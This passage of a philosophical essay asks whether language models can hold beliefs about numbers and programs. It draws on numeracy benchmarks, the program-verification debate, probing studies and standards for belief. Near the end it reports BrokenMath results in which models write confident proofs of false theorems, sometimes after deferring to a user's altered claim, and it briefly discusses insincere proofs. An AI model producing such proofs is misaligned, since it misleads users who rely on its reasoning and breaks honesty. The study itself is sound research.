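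"2 + 3" is a better test than "five", because no dictionary lists every sum. A model usually has to calculate to treat "1,847 + 365" as equivalent to "2,212". But then its stability across notations comes from an existing ability to do arithmetic, whereas constancy in vision is supposed to explain how a perceiver can represent size in the first place. Complete stability also isn't necessary for thinking about a number, since people can think about 7,919 without knowing that it is the thousandth prime. Stability across notations is therefore good evidence that a state is about more than spelling, but it can't mark where mathematical representation begins in the way constancy is supposed to mark where perception begins.

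### Numeracy tests in 2025 and 2026

In several tests, models that solve difficult mathematical problems did badly on apparently simple numerical ones. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models long lists of numbers and asked multiple-choice questions about them, such as which position between 20 and 80 holds the smallest number. Guessing would score 12.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.2 percent on finding a particular number, 27 percent on comparisons and 21.8 percent on questions that required averages or other summaries.

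The scores are low, but the lists averaged about 3,700 tokens. A person answering without notes would probably do badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know what the numbers were. The tests measure how well a model keeps track of positions in a long text as well as how well it compares numbers. Li and colleagues also couldn't test DeepSeek R1, a model designed to reason at length before answering, because the service was unavailable.

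*SenseMath* is better suited to the question of whether models grasp how numbers are related. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, wrote 4,800 problems in matched versions, some of which have a shortcut and some of which don't. For example, 98 × 14 is easy to work out as 100 × 14 minus 2 × 14, but no such trick helps with 73 × 14. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Qwen3 (8B and 30B) and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They had four main findings:

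- When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, the models used shortcuts in fewer than 40 percent of their responses to four-digit problems.
- When the prompt encouraged shortcuts, the more capable models became more accurate, by up to 15 percent, while the smallest ones didn't improve or got worse.
- When asked whether a problem had a shortcut, the models said yes to nearly all of them, including those that had none.
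- When asked to write new problems with a given kind of shortcut, they succeeded only 2 to 24 percent of the time.

A model that multiplies reliably has little need for a shortcut, so not using one is weak evidence of poor understanding. The last two findings are stronger evidence, because someone who sees why the trick works for 98 should also see that it doesn't work for 73 and be able to come up with another number like 98. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out shortcuts without understanding when and why they work.

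That conclusion applies to the five models tested, none of which was among the strongest available by late 2026. Ni (2026) describes elementary errors as common even in frontier models, but many of the tests in the survey date from 2024 and 2025. The newest models may not share the weaknesses found in older or smaller ones. Still, the earlier results show that a system can calculate fluently and be poor at judging how numbers are related, so correct answers alone are limited evidence of understanding in any model.

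### What a skeptic can still say

The interventions are strong evidence that these models do more than repeat sums from their training text. Their internal states have some of the structure of addition, and changing those states changes the answers as we would expect from that structure. Nanda's network is also relevant to perception-first theories, because it shows that at least one simple system can learn mathematical structure without senses. It learned the circular structure of addition modulo 113 from arbitrary codes, with no groups of objects and no human language.

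A skeptic can reply that having the right structure is not the same as representing numbers. An ordinary clock also adds by rotation. Five hours after nine o'clock it shows two o'clock, but it isn't thinking about 9, 5 or 2. This objection is strong against Nanda's network, which does little that a clock with 113 hours could not. It is less convincing for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a clock's position means something only to the people who read it, whereas the model itself can use the result of one addition to complete a date or as the input to a multiplication.

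The skeptic might then say that the model is using numerals in a sophisticated way, since "ends in 6" describes a numeral and the helix has circles for 10 and 100 because people write in base ten. But this objection would also apply to people who learned to add in columns. A stronger objection is that researchers have traced these mechanisms only for fairly small numbers, so it remains unknown whether the models would compute plus or something like quus for much larger ones.

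A skeptic may also object that a language model's states reflect what people write and not any facts about numbers, since the model is trained to predict text and gets sums right because most sums in the text are correct. If writers had consistently used "+" for some other operation, the same training would have produced a mechanism for that operation. But a child who grew up with those writers would also have learned the other operation, and we would conclude that "+" meant something different in her language, not that her thoughts weren't about numbers.

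## Does the exemption extend to code?

The mathematical exemption extends to what a program computes but not to what a machine does when it runs the program. Programmers often use the same words for both, so the difference is easy to miss. This short function in the programming language Python adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
def triangle(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
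        total = total + i
    return total
```

One claim about this function is that it returns 6 when *n* is 3. Another is that it does so within two milliseconds on a particular server.

The claim about 6 follows from Python's rules. The loop runs for *i* = 1, 2 and 3, so the total goes from 0 to 1, then 3, then 6. One can also prove that the function returns *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*. After the pass for *i*, the total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. This holds at the start, when *i* and the total are both 0. If it holds after one pass, the next pass adds *i* + 1, and *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so it holds after that pass too. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces proofs of this kind back to Alan Turing in 1948 and to John von Neumann.

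No proof of this kind shows that the function finishes within two milliseconds. That depends on the server's processor, what else the server is running and whether it has power, so someone has to time the function.

Even the provable claim depends on which rules apply. For *n* = 65,536, Python's rules give 2,147,516,416. A Java version that keeps the total in an ordinary "int" gives −2,147,450,880, because an "int" that passes 2,147,483,647 wraps around to the lowest negative value. Each result is provable from its own language's rules, but people have to learn from others which rules go with which text, just as they learn which number "17" stands for. The exemption can therefore cover the belief that the function returns 6 under Python's rules, but not the belief that Python programmers follow those rules.

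According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, people usually think of programs as abstract and machines as concrete, but James Moor argued in 1978 that this division is merely practical. The exemption doesn't depend on programs and machines being different kinds of thing. If an engineer built the function into a circuit, we would still need a proof to show what the function returns for every *n* and a clock to measure how long the circuit takes.

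### Fetzer's argument against program verification

Computer scientists argued about this distinction in the late 1980s. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification (proving that programs are correct), had written in 1969 that people can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer replied that this claim confuses algorithms with programs. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but they can't prove how a program will perform because it is a causal model of that structure.

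Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives a summary of the argument by three of Fetzer's critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which they can.
3. So people have little to gain, and much to lose, from seeking guarantees that nobody can have.

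Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first step describes what supporters of verification believe.

Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a goal that nobody had, since many technical papers carefully describe the limits of verification. Fetzer responded that Hoare did have this goal. He also denied having called verification useless. He had argued that "absolute" verification is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, while "relative" verification applies to them but isn't conclusive.

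Barwise's reply is the most useful one for the exemption. He holds that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of a computer, and applies to the computer itself only as far as the model fits it. He calls forgetting this difference the Fallacy of Identification. But the same is true of all applied mathematics, including the mathematics of planetary orbits, and is no reason to stop using it. Computers are also unusually easy to model. Bevier, Smith and Young point out that there is little difference between a physical AND gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, and the corresponding function in logic.

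A correction to Barwise's article shows what the two sides disagreed about. The mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that Barwise had left some words out of his quotation from Hoare, who wrote of the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean a machine's actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that nobody can prove what a program will do in actual surroundings, but Hoare is right that people can prove what follows from the mathematical description.

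RVS, a computer science group in Bielefeld, has a different objection to Fetzer. It argues that one can't say what a system is without some idea of how it is supposed to behave. If nothing counts as an adding machine unless it adds correctly, then it is certain, without any observation, that adding machines add correctly. But someone still has to find out whether the box on the desk is an adding machine.

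Recent practice also supports the distinction. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions have all been formally verified. Its developers still test its speed, the code that their proofs assume is correct, and whether the functions do what people wanted. Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that proofs make testing unnecessary. This seems right about the third step. But none of these replies refutes the second step, provided that "program" means something a physical machine executes.

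### Three apples and a braking car

Applied arithmetic divides in the same way. If exactly three apples are on the table and exactly two others are in the bowl, then exactly five are in one place or the other. Like the logical restatement of 7 + 5 = 12, this would be true even if apples didn't exist. But someone has to look or feel to find out that three apples are on the table.

Moving the apples adds another empirical claim. If someone tips the three apples into the bowl, it will contain five, but three drops of water tipped onto two may make a single puddle. Arithmetic doesn't tell us which things keep their identity when we put them together. An application to code needs similar help from outside:

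| Abstract claim | Application | What the application also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 = 5 | Tipping these three apples in with those two will give five | Apples don't merge or disappear |
| The function returns 6 for 3 | This server will display 6 | The server follows Python's rules |
| The program outputs "brake" if its input is below 5 | The car will brake if an obstacle is less than 5 meters away | The input is the distance in meters, and the brakes work |

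Barwise thought cases like the braking car raise a bigger problem than the one Fetzer identified. A program can meet its specification exactly and still fail because its designers didn't foresee a situation or what a user would do. Barwise wrote that modeling a computer is "a piece of cake" compared with modeling its users.

These applications are mixed cases, like the thought that 17 dolphins are in the bay, and the exemption covers only their abstract part. A thinker without senses might fully understand the program's comparison with 5 but have no beliefs about obstacles or brakes.

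Some programs' results depend on both the rules and facts about the world. If a program prints "good morning" before noon, the rules determine what it prints for each reading of the clock, but not what the clock reads.

### Could a learner work out Java from its text?

Even if beliefs about abstract programs don't require perception, a learner that has only text might have no way to acquire them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue for this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets no compiler (the software that turns code into instructions for a machine) and no examples of inputs with their outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair, because the training data contain nothing about how to execute code.

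Bender and Koller's argument in "Climbing towards NLU" doesn't depend on perception. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, which can be abstract, such as a bank account or a file system. For a Java program, it is a function from inputs to outputs. If they are right, the exemption removes one obstacle to a text-only model's beliefs about code, but the model still can't learn from form alone what the form stands for.

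The form of code may reveal a little more about its meaning than they allow, because people write programs for a purpose. If "+" meant multiplication, the loop in the function above would always return 0, because it starts from 0, so nobody would write it. A learner might notice that loops with "+" tend to start from 0 and loops with "*" from 1. That is a clue that 0 makes no difference to "+" and 1 makes none to "*". But such clues fall far short of what the learner would need to execute a program.

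Code on GitHub also contains tests, which give much better clues. A programmer who wrote the function above might add the line "assert triangle(3) == 6", which stops the program with an error if the two sides differ. Since people mostly publish tests that pass, such lines show what programs return. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from tests, but only if its developer equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They regard this as partial grounding, not learning from form alone.

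That reply is correct about their thought experiment, but it is a weaker objection in the case of actual language models, because their training text includes tests as well as manuals and worked examples. Whether a model needs special equipment to use them is an empirical question.

### What assertions can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much a perfect learner could get from assertions. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding program it chooses, which is far more than any collection of code offers. After finitely many questions, it must produce a summary of each expression. A second procedure, which can't ask questions, must then tell from two summaries and the surrounding program whether the expressions have the same value in that program. If it always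 can, the learner has "emulated" the language.

Success is possible if the language is "strongly transparent", which means that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Simple sums of whole numbers are an example. The learner can proceed as follows:

1. List all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, with shorter ones first.
2. For a given expression, ask about each string in turn whether it has the same value.
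3. Stop at the first "yes", and use that string's place in the list as the summary.

The first match for both "2+2" and "3+1" is "4", so they get the same summary. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list.

This learner finds out which expressions are equal, but not which objects they stand for. If Benacerraf was right that arithmetic describes a structure rather than particular objects, there may be nothing further to find out. Someone who thinks numbers are particular objects will think the learner still has to find out which ones the expressions stand for.

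Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent. In Python, "x + 6" is 8 where *x* is 2 and 9 where *x* is 3. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is impossible for one family of such languages. Every language in the family follows Python's rules but also has a constant, M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages contain a function that checks whether a number *n* is less than M. The learner doesn't know M but has to summarize this function well enough for the second procedure to tell when the function is equivalent to "True".

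Suppose the learner queries many values of *n* up to 1,000 and always gets the answer that the function is equivalent to "True". It would get the same answers whether M was infinite or 1,001, so it produces the same summary in both cases. But when *n* is 1,001, the function gives "True" if M is infinite and "False" if M is 1,001. The second procedure will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. If the learner queried values up to a billion, the same problem would arise with a larger M.

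The impossibility result depends on allowing M to be infinite. If M had to be a whole number, the learner could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it got its first "no". Merrill and colleagues also note that the learner can find M quickly if programs use only values of *n* below some limit. For a limit of a million, it would need about 20 questions, halving the range each time. The proof also counts a single mistake as failure, which is stricter than how we judge whether a person knows Python.

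As with Kripke's quus, any finite set of answers fits more than one rule, and eyesight would not help to tell which rule is correct. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who knew its value could run all the programs, and a line of text could give that value. The theorem therefore shows that learning from assertions is limited, but it does not show that senses are needed.

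*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses information theory to put bounds on how accurately a learner can recover what speakers mean from what they write. The text leaves out the situation in which people speak. A learner needs to know that situation to understand "she left it over there", but not to understand a program that takes no input from its surroundings, because the program's text and the rules of its language determine what it computes.

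### A robot in a grid world

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether a real model learns what programs do. They used a simple language called Karel, in which programs steer a robot around a grid of 64 squares with obstacles and markers. Their version had five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The robot and its grid existed only as rows of symbols.

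The training text contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. For each one, it included five starting grids, the five grids that the program produced from them, and then the program itself. It never included the grids from partway through a program's run. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned from scratch to predict this text. After training, it wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time when given five new pairs of grids.

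The model first learned what programs look like. About a fifth of the way through training, it answered every problem with nine "pick up a marker" operations. Its programs then became more varied, but three-quarters of the way through, only about 25 percent were correct. Nearly all the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read three facts from the model's internal activity as it wrote each operation: where the robot would be relative to its starting square, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most powerful probe scored 82.3 percent. The training text never showed these intermediate states, so the model couldn't have copied them.

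The probe might have worked out the robot's states from activity that contained only the starting grid and a record of the operations so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the operations new meanings and trained new probes to read what the robot's state would have been under those meanings. They kept the model and its programs the same. If the model's activity were only a record of operations, the new probes should have been about as accurate as the old ones, since the same record can be interpreted equally well under either set of meanings.

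In one version they only exchanged left and right, and in the other they changed all five operations. These are the probes' scores, in percent, for the robot's current state:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All operations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings did best in every row, which suggests that the model's activity carried information about the robot's real state. However, exchanging left and right mostly mirrors the original path, so a probe could find the original state and reflect it, and one would expect a small difference. Changing all the operations produces a larger difference, but four of the five operations then turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction may be harder to track. The most convincing evidence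 is that the advantage over the mirror-image version grew as the model got better at writing correct programs.

This is good evidence that a model can learn some program semantics from text that pairs programs with their results. Bender and Koller thought a developer would have to give the model a special ability to interpret such examples, but nobody did so here. However, every program in the training text came with correct inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could learn Java from code alone. It also doesn't show that the model *used* the information the probes read. Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to read but didn't change the model's activity, as the strongest studies of arithmetic did to observe the effect on the answer.

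### Predicting what code will do

Larger models can often predict what real code returns without running it. CRUXEval, a common test of this, consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced a model trained partly on records of Python programs as they ran. Such a record gives each line the computer runs, followed by the values of the variables. For the function at the start of this section, it would show the total changing from 0 to 1, 3 and 6.

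This training helps with prediction in particular. When Meta added the records for a smaller version of the model, its CRUXEval score rose from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, according to Meta's figures cited in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026). Its score on a test of fixing real software hardly changed, from 18.6 to 18.4 percent. Predicting what a program will do and repairing one seem to be partly separate skills.

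In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that the full-sized model scored 85 percent on CRUXEval. About 73 percent of its wrong answers were strings of characters, although strings made up only 46 percent of the correct answers. Rahmani then tested it on short programs that applied several operations in a row. It solved all 70 problems with five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data, but only 25 percent of those with five operations on strings.

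Rahmani attributes this to how text reaches the model. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but the tokenizer divides "a-.-.b" differently, so that token doesn't appear. When a program splits "a-.-.b" at each "-.", the model has trouble finding the places to split. A person who can't make out the letters on a page might make similar mistakes while knowing what splitting a string means. So these errors are weak evidence that the model has the semantics wrong.

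Another experiment separated keeping track of values from keeping track of the program. The model followed a series of assignments that rearranged the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 assignments, mainly because it miscopied a line and then continued from the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model was still 90 percent accurate after 128 assignments.

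Chen and colleagues used harder programs, mostly from programming contests. They asked models for the final output on an input that needed few steps and on one that needed more, and for the values of certain variables during and after a loop. None of the models could run code. The table gives the percentage correct among completed answers:

| Model | Output, fewer steps | Output, more steps | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
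|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of 120 questions on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. No other setting produced a correct answer.

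These failures could occur even if the models have the rules right. In one program, the easier input took 5 passes through a loop and the harder one took 1,002. A system that carried out each pass correctly 99.9 percent of the time would complete all 1,002 without an error only about 37 percent of the time. People also lose their place in long calculations they understand. Chen and colleagues caution that the harder tasks differed in other ways too, such as the size of the values and the form of the answer, so the number of steps may not explain the whole decline.

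A better test of whether a model follows a program's meaning is to change the program's wording and keep its meaning, or the reverse. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) did the first, rewriting CRUXEval programs without changing what they compute, and separately altered the inputs. Most models did slightly worse, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse. Treating "x + x" and "2 * x" alike is the nearest thing in code to perceptual constancy, and by this measure at least one advanced model had quite imperfect constancy.

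*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports an experiment of the second kind. The researchers gave models a program and the formal rules of its language, and asked whether the program would run successfully or break one of the rules. In some versions they swapped or disguised familiar keywords so that a model had to rely on the rules it was given. Accuracy fell sharply, and the researchers conclude that the models still depend heavily on patterns from their training.

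This is a more serious problem than errors in long calculations, because it suggests that the models' predictions depend partly on what a word usually means, not just on the rules in force. A programmer who learned that "while" now meant "if" would make mistakes too, but could get the right answer by working slowly. The tests covered only open-source coding models, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. The models may also have a narrower kind of competence, since someone can know Python's rules well and still be poor at applying invented ones.

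### What running code adds

Many systems now run the code they write and read the output. This gives them evidence about facts that no one could prove from Python's rules alone, such as how long a function takes on a given server or whether the server runs out of memory.

Running code can also check beliefs about the abstract program. If a model predicts that the function will return 5 for an input of 3 and the run prints 6, the prediction is probably wrong, since modern computers rarely make mistakes in addition. The check relies on the empirical assumption that the machine followed Python's rules, but the belief is still about the abstract program. Similarly, someone who uses a calculator to check that 7,919 is prime has empirical support for a belief about a number.

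Each run checks only one input, so a program can pass every test and still go wrong on an input nobody tried. Paulson compares testing software to driving a car that works beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The proof that the function returns *n*(*n* + 1)/2 covers every *n*, so testing can't replace it.

In the languages with the unknown constant M, the learner fails because it has to finish asking questions before it knows which program it will face. A model that can run code would avoid this problem, since it could run that program with the *n* it contains. However, no number of runs could show that M is infinite.

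Running code also weakens one reason for denying that text-only models perceive, which is that tokens reach them only after human writers have done the perceiving. A machine produces the output of a run, so a model that reads it is in causal contact with physical events without anyone having to perceive them first. The same is true of many of the records that Meta's model learned from.

Causal contact isn't enough for perception in Burge's sense. A reported time of two milliseconds might mean that the function took two milliseconds, or that it took one and the measurement added another. A system that only repeated the figure would be like the light-sensitive cell, whose output doesn't distinguish a strong lamp from a near one. A system that combined several readings, and kept its estimate of the function's speed steady while the measurement delays varied, would have something closer to a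 perceptual constancy. None of the experiments on execution prediction tested for this. Such an ability would help explain a model's beliefs about the server, but the belief that the function returns 6 for an input of 3 needs no contact with any machine.

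## What would make a model's mathematical states beliefs?

If mathematical thought does not require perception, a language model might believe that 91 is not prime, provided that it meets any other conditions on belief. To many people, 91 looks prime until they notice that it equals 7 × 13. A student who writes "91 is not prime" may have found the factors, trusted a teacher or guessed. If the student guessed, they wrote something true without believing it.

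### From numbers to propositions

A state can represent something without being a belief. Burge (2014) argues in *Reply to Block* that the most fundamental division among representations is between states that only pick things out and states with propositional structure. A perception has the form of a noun phrase, such as "that round body", in which "round" and "body" help identify the thing perceived. A propositional state also has an element, like the verb phrase "is not prime", whose main function is not to identify anything.

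If Burge is right, the internal states that researchers have linked to numbers in language models are not beliefs, even if they represent numbers. A state for 91 that helps a model produce sums corresponds only to the noun phrase "91".

Burge holds that propositional structure marks an ability to make propositional inferences. For example, someone who believes that 91 is not prime, and that every number on a list is prime, can infer that 91 is not on the list. This inference depends on "not" and "every", and an inference about dolphins and fish could have the same form. In Burge's view, the step from seeing a round body to believing that there is one is not an inference of this kind.

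Language models often write out inferences like this. A model has to come up with the conclusion itself, and can do so for lists that nobody has written before. This answers the objection that the structure is only in the sentences, as it is when a printer produces a well-formed argument, because a printer receives the conclusion along with the premises. A better reason for doubt is that inference should depend on form, and the experiments that swapped a programming language's keywords suggest that models rely heavily on familiar content. People do too. They accept invalid arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion. The ability to infer therefore seems to come in degrees.

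### Four standards for a belief about 91

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking inside a model for a state that marks claims as true or false. They propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires | In the case of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about claims on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs | It marks "91 is not prime" as true and "91 is prime" as false |
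| Coherence | It treats equivalent claims alike and extends to logical combinations | It also marks "91 is composite" and "91 is not prime and 97 is prime" as true |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | The method that works for "91 is not prime" also works for "Paris is in France" |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce text | If researchers switch the mark to "false", the model stops suggesting 7 equal rows for 91 chairs |

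Accuracy isn't enough to make a state a belief, because other properties can coincide with truth. A state that tracked what most people accept would be right that Paris is the capital of France, but it might well be wrong about whether 91 is prime. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The original statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about as good as guessing. A probe that fails on "Paris is not the capital of France" can hardly show whether a model believes that 91 is not prime.

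Coherence is a special difficulty in mathematics because strict coherence would require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of every theorem that follows from them, and no mathematician is. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, which seems reasonable, but some gaps are worse than others. Accepting both "91 = 7 × 13" and "91 is prime" is worse than having no view on a hard theorem, because the model has missed a very short inference rather than a very long one.

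The evidence on uniformity is slightly negative. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's internal activity that separates truth from falsehood can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic standard that makes a state useful to the people studying it, which is a good reason not to require it here. If thoughts about numbers and thoughts about cities have different sources, a believer might track truth differently in each.

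Use is the hardest standard to test, because nobody knows in general how a model turns what it accepts into what it writes. A model that aimed to deceive would do better with true beliefs, as an honest model would, but it would write different things. The interventions on addition showed that models use their number states, but those interventions changed which number a model was working with, not whether it accepted a claim.

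### Behavior, observation and sequence prediction

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it is part of the best explanation of how the system behaves, and they don't require anyone to examine the system's internals. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, Davidson thought an interpreter must begin by assuming that most of a subject's beliefs are true, since otherwise the interpreter couldn't make sense of them. In Lewis's version of this principle of charity, the interpreter also attributes the errors that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. If a model had learned from texts that consistently called 91 prime, Lewis's interpreter might expect it to believe that 91 is prime.

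Herrmann and Levinstein think the behavior of language models is too limited for us to infer their beliefs from it. One can find out what people believe by offering them a dollar if a claim is true, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. This limitation is less serious in mathematics. A model can factor 91, explain why its factors show that it isn't prime, and find the mistake in a bad argument that it is. Mathematics teachers have little more evidence of what their students believe.

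In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They treat everyday observations as data, such as the observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then use assumptions about how mental states fit together to conclude that it has the other mental states that make up a mind.

Cappelen and Dever also criticize two common arguments against AI cognition. The first is that models predict text, so they *just* predict text. They reply that a van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, but nobody concludes that it is just pigments in oil. The second is that a system's mistakes are evidence that it has no mind. But children have minds and make many strange mistakes.

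Both are good replies to someone who denies that models have any beliefs, but they are less helpful for deciding whether a model has a particular belief. A child who insists that 91 is prime has a mind, but she probably doesn't believe that 91 is not prime. The appeal to observation has a similar weakness, because people also say that a calculator "knows" what 7 × 13 is. To exclude the calculator, Cappelen and Dever have to rely on the other states that normally accompany knowledge, so the behavior surrounding an answer matters more than the answer.

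Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argued in 2022 that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein object that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth in many areas because it helps them survive. This objection to Shanahan's inference is sound, but it shows only that a system trained to predict text *could* have beliefs.

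Shanahan's position was narrower than the quotation suggests. He distinguished the bare model from larger systems built around it, and he tied belief in the full sense to the ability to update on evidence from the world. In mathematics, a factorization can be that evidence, and a model can produce one without senses. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character. We could then say that the character believes 91 is not prime without attributing this belief to the model. This description is attractive if the character changes its mind about 91 whenever a user does.

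### When an irrelevant detail changes the answer

A belief that 91 is not prime should survive a change of wording or the addition of irrelevant facts, such as that somebody wrote the 91 in green ink. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this kind of stability by turning school word problems into templates, which let them change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. Models became less accurate when only the numbers changed.

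The researchers then added details that sounded relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Across the models tested, such details reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent.

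Cappelen and Dever respond to such findings by pointing out that human reasoning is fragile too. A French experiment from around 1980 supports them. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. This mistake doesn't show that the children had no beliefs about addition. They had learned to use every number in a school problem, and a model may have picked up the same habit from text.

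But the comparison only partly helps a defender of models. The children knew how to add, but their answers are poor evidence that they believed the captain was 36. Similarly, a model that subtracts the small kiwis may have beliefs about subtraction, but we should hesitate to say it believes there are 185 kiwis. The models in Mirzadeh's study are also two years old, and there are now much better ones.

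### Proofs of false theorems

Agreeing to prove something false is a more serious failure, because a proof is supposed to give reasons for believing its conclusion. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested ten models on 504 false statements. They had GPT-5-mini alter problems from 2025 competitions, then asked an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist to refine the results and discard any that were meaningless or too obvious. One original problem asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has at least one root that is not a real number. The altered version asked for a proof that all its roots are real.

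A model failed if it tried to prove the false statement. It passed if it identified the mistake or proved the original theorem instead without comment. Three runs of GPT-5-mini classified each response by majority vote, which matched human labels in 95 percent of 250 test cases. GPT-5 did best, but it still tried to prove 29 percent of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2 percent.

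The researchers also checked whether each model could prove the original theorems. These are some of the failure rates, in percent, for the problems that required proofs:

| Model | Original theorem solved | Original theorem not solved | All false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5 | 47.7 | 38.9 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.6 | 46.8 | 42.8 |
| o4-mini | 37.1 | 62.5 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
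| Qwen3-235B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 78.8 |

When a model can't solve the original problem, it probably has no view about the theorem and is bluffing when it gives a false proof. It is more puzzling that, for about a fifth of the theorems GPT-5 proved, it also "proved" a conflicting statement. If a proof were always a sign of belief, GPT-5 would often believe contradictory things.

A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the statement in the question as true. Students who read "Show that the answer is 40" usually assume that it is 40, because teachers rarely set impossible problems. This explanation fits the finding that DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34.1 percentage points when a prompt told it to check the statement first. The model could apparently detect many of the errors but didn't check for them unless prompted.

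Trust in the user does not fully explain these failures. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its answer with a false one, and then asked it to prove "its" theorem. Failure rates rose by up to 15.6 points. Selecting answers by reported confidence helped only a little. When the researchers had two Qwen models answer each question 16 times and kept either the most or the least confident answer, failure rates fell by at most 6.4 points.

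These tests measure what models write, so they can't distinguish a model that accepts a false theorem from one that internally represents it as false but writes a proof anyway. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards could help distinguish them. If a state that met all four represented the theorem as false while the model was writing its proof, the model would best be described as insincere. If the state changed to "true" as soon as the user asked for the proof, the model would have changed its mind because of a request, which isn't evidence for the theorem.

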